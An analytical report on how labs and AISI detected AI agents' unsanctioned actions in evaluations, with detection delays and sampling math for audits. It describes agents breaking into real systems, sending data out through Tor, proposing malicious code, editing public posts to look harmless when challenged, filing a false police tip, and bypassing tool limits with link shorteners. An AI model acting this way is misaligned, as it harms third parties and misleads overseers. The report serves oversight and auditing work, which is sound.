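The July search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic had used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

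The review didn't cover every run it should have. No one could have seen this from the figure of 141,006, which counts only the runs that Anthropic searched. The gap came to light only when someone had to compile the records for an outsider. Comparing the list of searched runs with an independent list, such as the model service's record of every session, might have exposed it sooner.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

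The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but less so about scope violations in general. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts because they contained no sign of internet access. It would have missed an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal server.

Finding the four incidents again is also a weak test of the search. Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the search, and a method that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time.

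### A network alert at the UK AI Security Institute

In AISI's test, agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI had not told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet or not to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the challenge.

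On 28 July AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and manual analysis by experts. It found that the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. With so few runs, it didn't need to choose which to read, so it is unlikely to have missed unsanctioned actions in this evaluation by leaving runs out. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have overlooked.

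Still, the alert depended partly on luck. It came because an agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. Ordinary internet traffic was permitted and would not have looked suspicious, so an agent that kept to it might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general monitoring, and that a monitor built to follow the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

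A maintainer of the project also noticed something wrong and refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A reviewer who looked only at the final state of the project's page could therefore be misled, but the trace would still contain the edits.

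One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A judge that reads one run at a time would see a later agent using an account with no explanation of where it came from. Reviewers have to connect such a run to the earlier one to understand it.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort rather than separate incidents, so the number of runs is a better basis for a rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs.

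Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

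Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account that quotes the company's report, lists the written limits. They banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

The tip shows a familiar weakness of prohibition lists, because whether it broke a stated limit depends on whether a false witness statement counts as "destructive". The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that it does, but a software rule that looked for deleted data would not flag it. The tip fell outside the authorization either way. A competent person asked to try out web pages would understand that the job didn't include inventing evidence in a murder case, and Anthropic had no right to permit that.

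Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police then found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

The police record is useful because it independently confirms that the submission arrived. But it could not have alerted anyone, because nobody at the police department had reason to reread a message in the spam folder. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

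Anthropic's July search wouldn't have found the tip, because it covered cybersecurity evaluations and the tip occurred in a test of ordinary web tasks. The larger search included many other kinds of evaluation, but it reported only cases at least as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and the other behaviours it describes as significantly less severe. The company's September statement that it had found no other cases as severe as the break-ins can therefore still be true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean there were no other violations.

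The other behaviours were exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

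### How long did detection take?

| Case | Earliest action | Discovery | Delay | First notice to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, three incidents found in July | April | 24 July | about 3 months | 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | about 7 months | by 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | by 4 August |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |

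AISI had the shortest delay because an alarm was running while the agents worked. Anthropic found its incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to review old records.

A long delay can also destroy the evidence. An organisation that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, would have deleted the January transcripts before August. The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because it can't include violations that nobody has found yet.

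### Reading the right record and misjudging it

Anthropic misjudged the records it did find when it first reported on its incidents in July. It argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Its main evidence was what the models had written in their reasoning.

In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had acted on an honest mistake, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was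 unambiguous.

Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions were no more reliable than its reasoning. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

In most of the reruns, Anthropic's newest model, an internal research model, carried on attacking. In the original incident it had stopped once it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic described in July as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The reruns weaken that conclusion, because the original outcome may have been lucky. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

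None of this changed the finding that the agents had entered systems without permission, because that finding was based on their actions. An auditor can report what an agent did soon after discovering it, but explaining why the agent did it requires separate evidence and more time.

AISI's incident raised the same problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

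The people in these experiments really were simulated. A model that concludes this is right, even if its reasons are bad, and it might behave differently in a real setting. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating unwanted actions as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems the safer rule for an audit of scope, since an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can delete real files. Discounting such actions has already failed once, when the reasoning of Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's own monitor.

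People can also dismiss a correct warning. In a separate review of the environments it uses to train its models, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Who reviewed the network logs?

Members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the July incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026), the representative who led the request, called the reply insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected outbound traffic, which he said the company had not addressed. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

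The answers would show what kind of failure had occurred. If nobody collected the logs, more logging is needed. If someone collected them but nobody read them, someone needs to be assigned to read them. If someone saw the traffic and thought it harmless, better rules about what to report are needed. Anthropic had acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least some logs existed.

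OpenAI's case shows why it matters whether anyone saw the activity earlier. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that an internal team had observed its models' unauthorized communication as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it as significant. The company disclosed it publicly about eight weeks later. More logging wouldn't have helped, because people had already seen the activity and needed a rule about whom to tell.

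Casar also asked what period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth. Readers of the July report could not have deduced that it existed, but they could have noticed that searching many runs is weak evidence of having found every incident without a description of what the search left out.

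Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The way the July review began supports his argument, although Anthropic later found the police tip in its own logs. He also objected that outsiders couldn't test the company's claims about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

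Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can extend. The wider access is valuable because METR can look for incidents that Anthropic missed as well as reassess the cases it selected. AISI also planned to have METR review its own incident.

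### How much can a clean sample rule out?

An organisation with too many runs to review can read a random sample, as long as it knows how little a clean sample rules out. Suppose that a share p of all runs contains a violation and that reviewers read n runs chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

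(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. This assumes that they recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only a share r, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (r × n)

Reviewers who catch half of the violations can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 0.2%. The bound is much looser for small evaluations. The five models that took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs of AISI's test could, as a group, have a true rate of almost 7%.

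Even 0.1% is a high rate for serious incidents. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about an 88% chance of containing none of the six. In that case, the reviewers would have missed every break-in, though they could have correctly concluded that fewer than about 140 of the runs contained one.

A targeted search is much better than random sampling at finding rare violations. Anthropic's filter for signs of internet access reduced 481 million transcripts to a number that a model could read. Random sampling can check the transcripts such a filter discards, but would reveal only large errors. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts and found no violations, up to about 470,000 of them could still contain one. To show that fewer than 100 did, reviewers would have to read about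 14 million, more than the roughly 9 million the filter passed on.

Reviewers must also choose individual runs at random for the bound to hold. If they pick a few evaluations and read every run in each, they get weaker evidence than from the same number of randomly chosen runs, because violations tend to cluster within evaluations. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July findings came from the same evaluation and attacked the same company. Finding no violations in one month's sample also doesn't guarantee a low rate the next month, because a new model or a misconfigured connection can change the rate suddenly.

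Coverage errors weaken the bound most. Suppose the list a company samples from omits 1% of its runs, as Anthropic's first search omitted a set of transcripts. The sample provides no information about the omitted runs, all of which might contain violations, so the bound for all runs rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Reading 30,000 runs instead of 3,000 would lower it only to about 1.01%. Finding the omitted runs and sampling from the full list would bring it back to 0.1% without extra reading.
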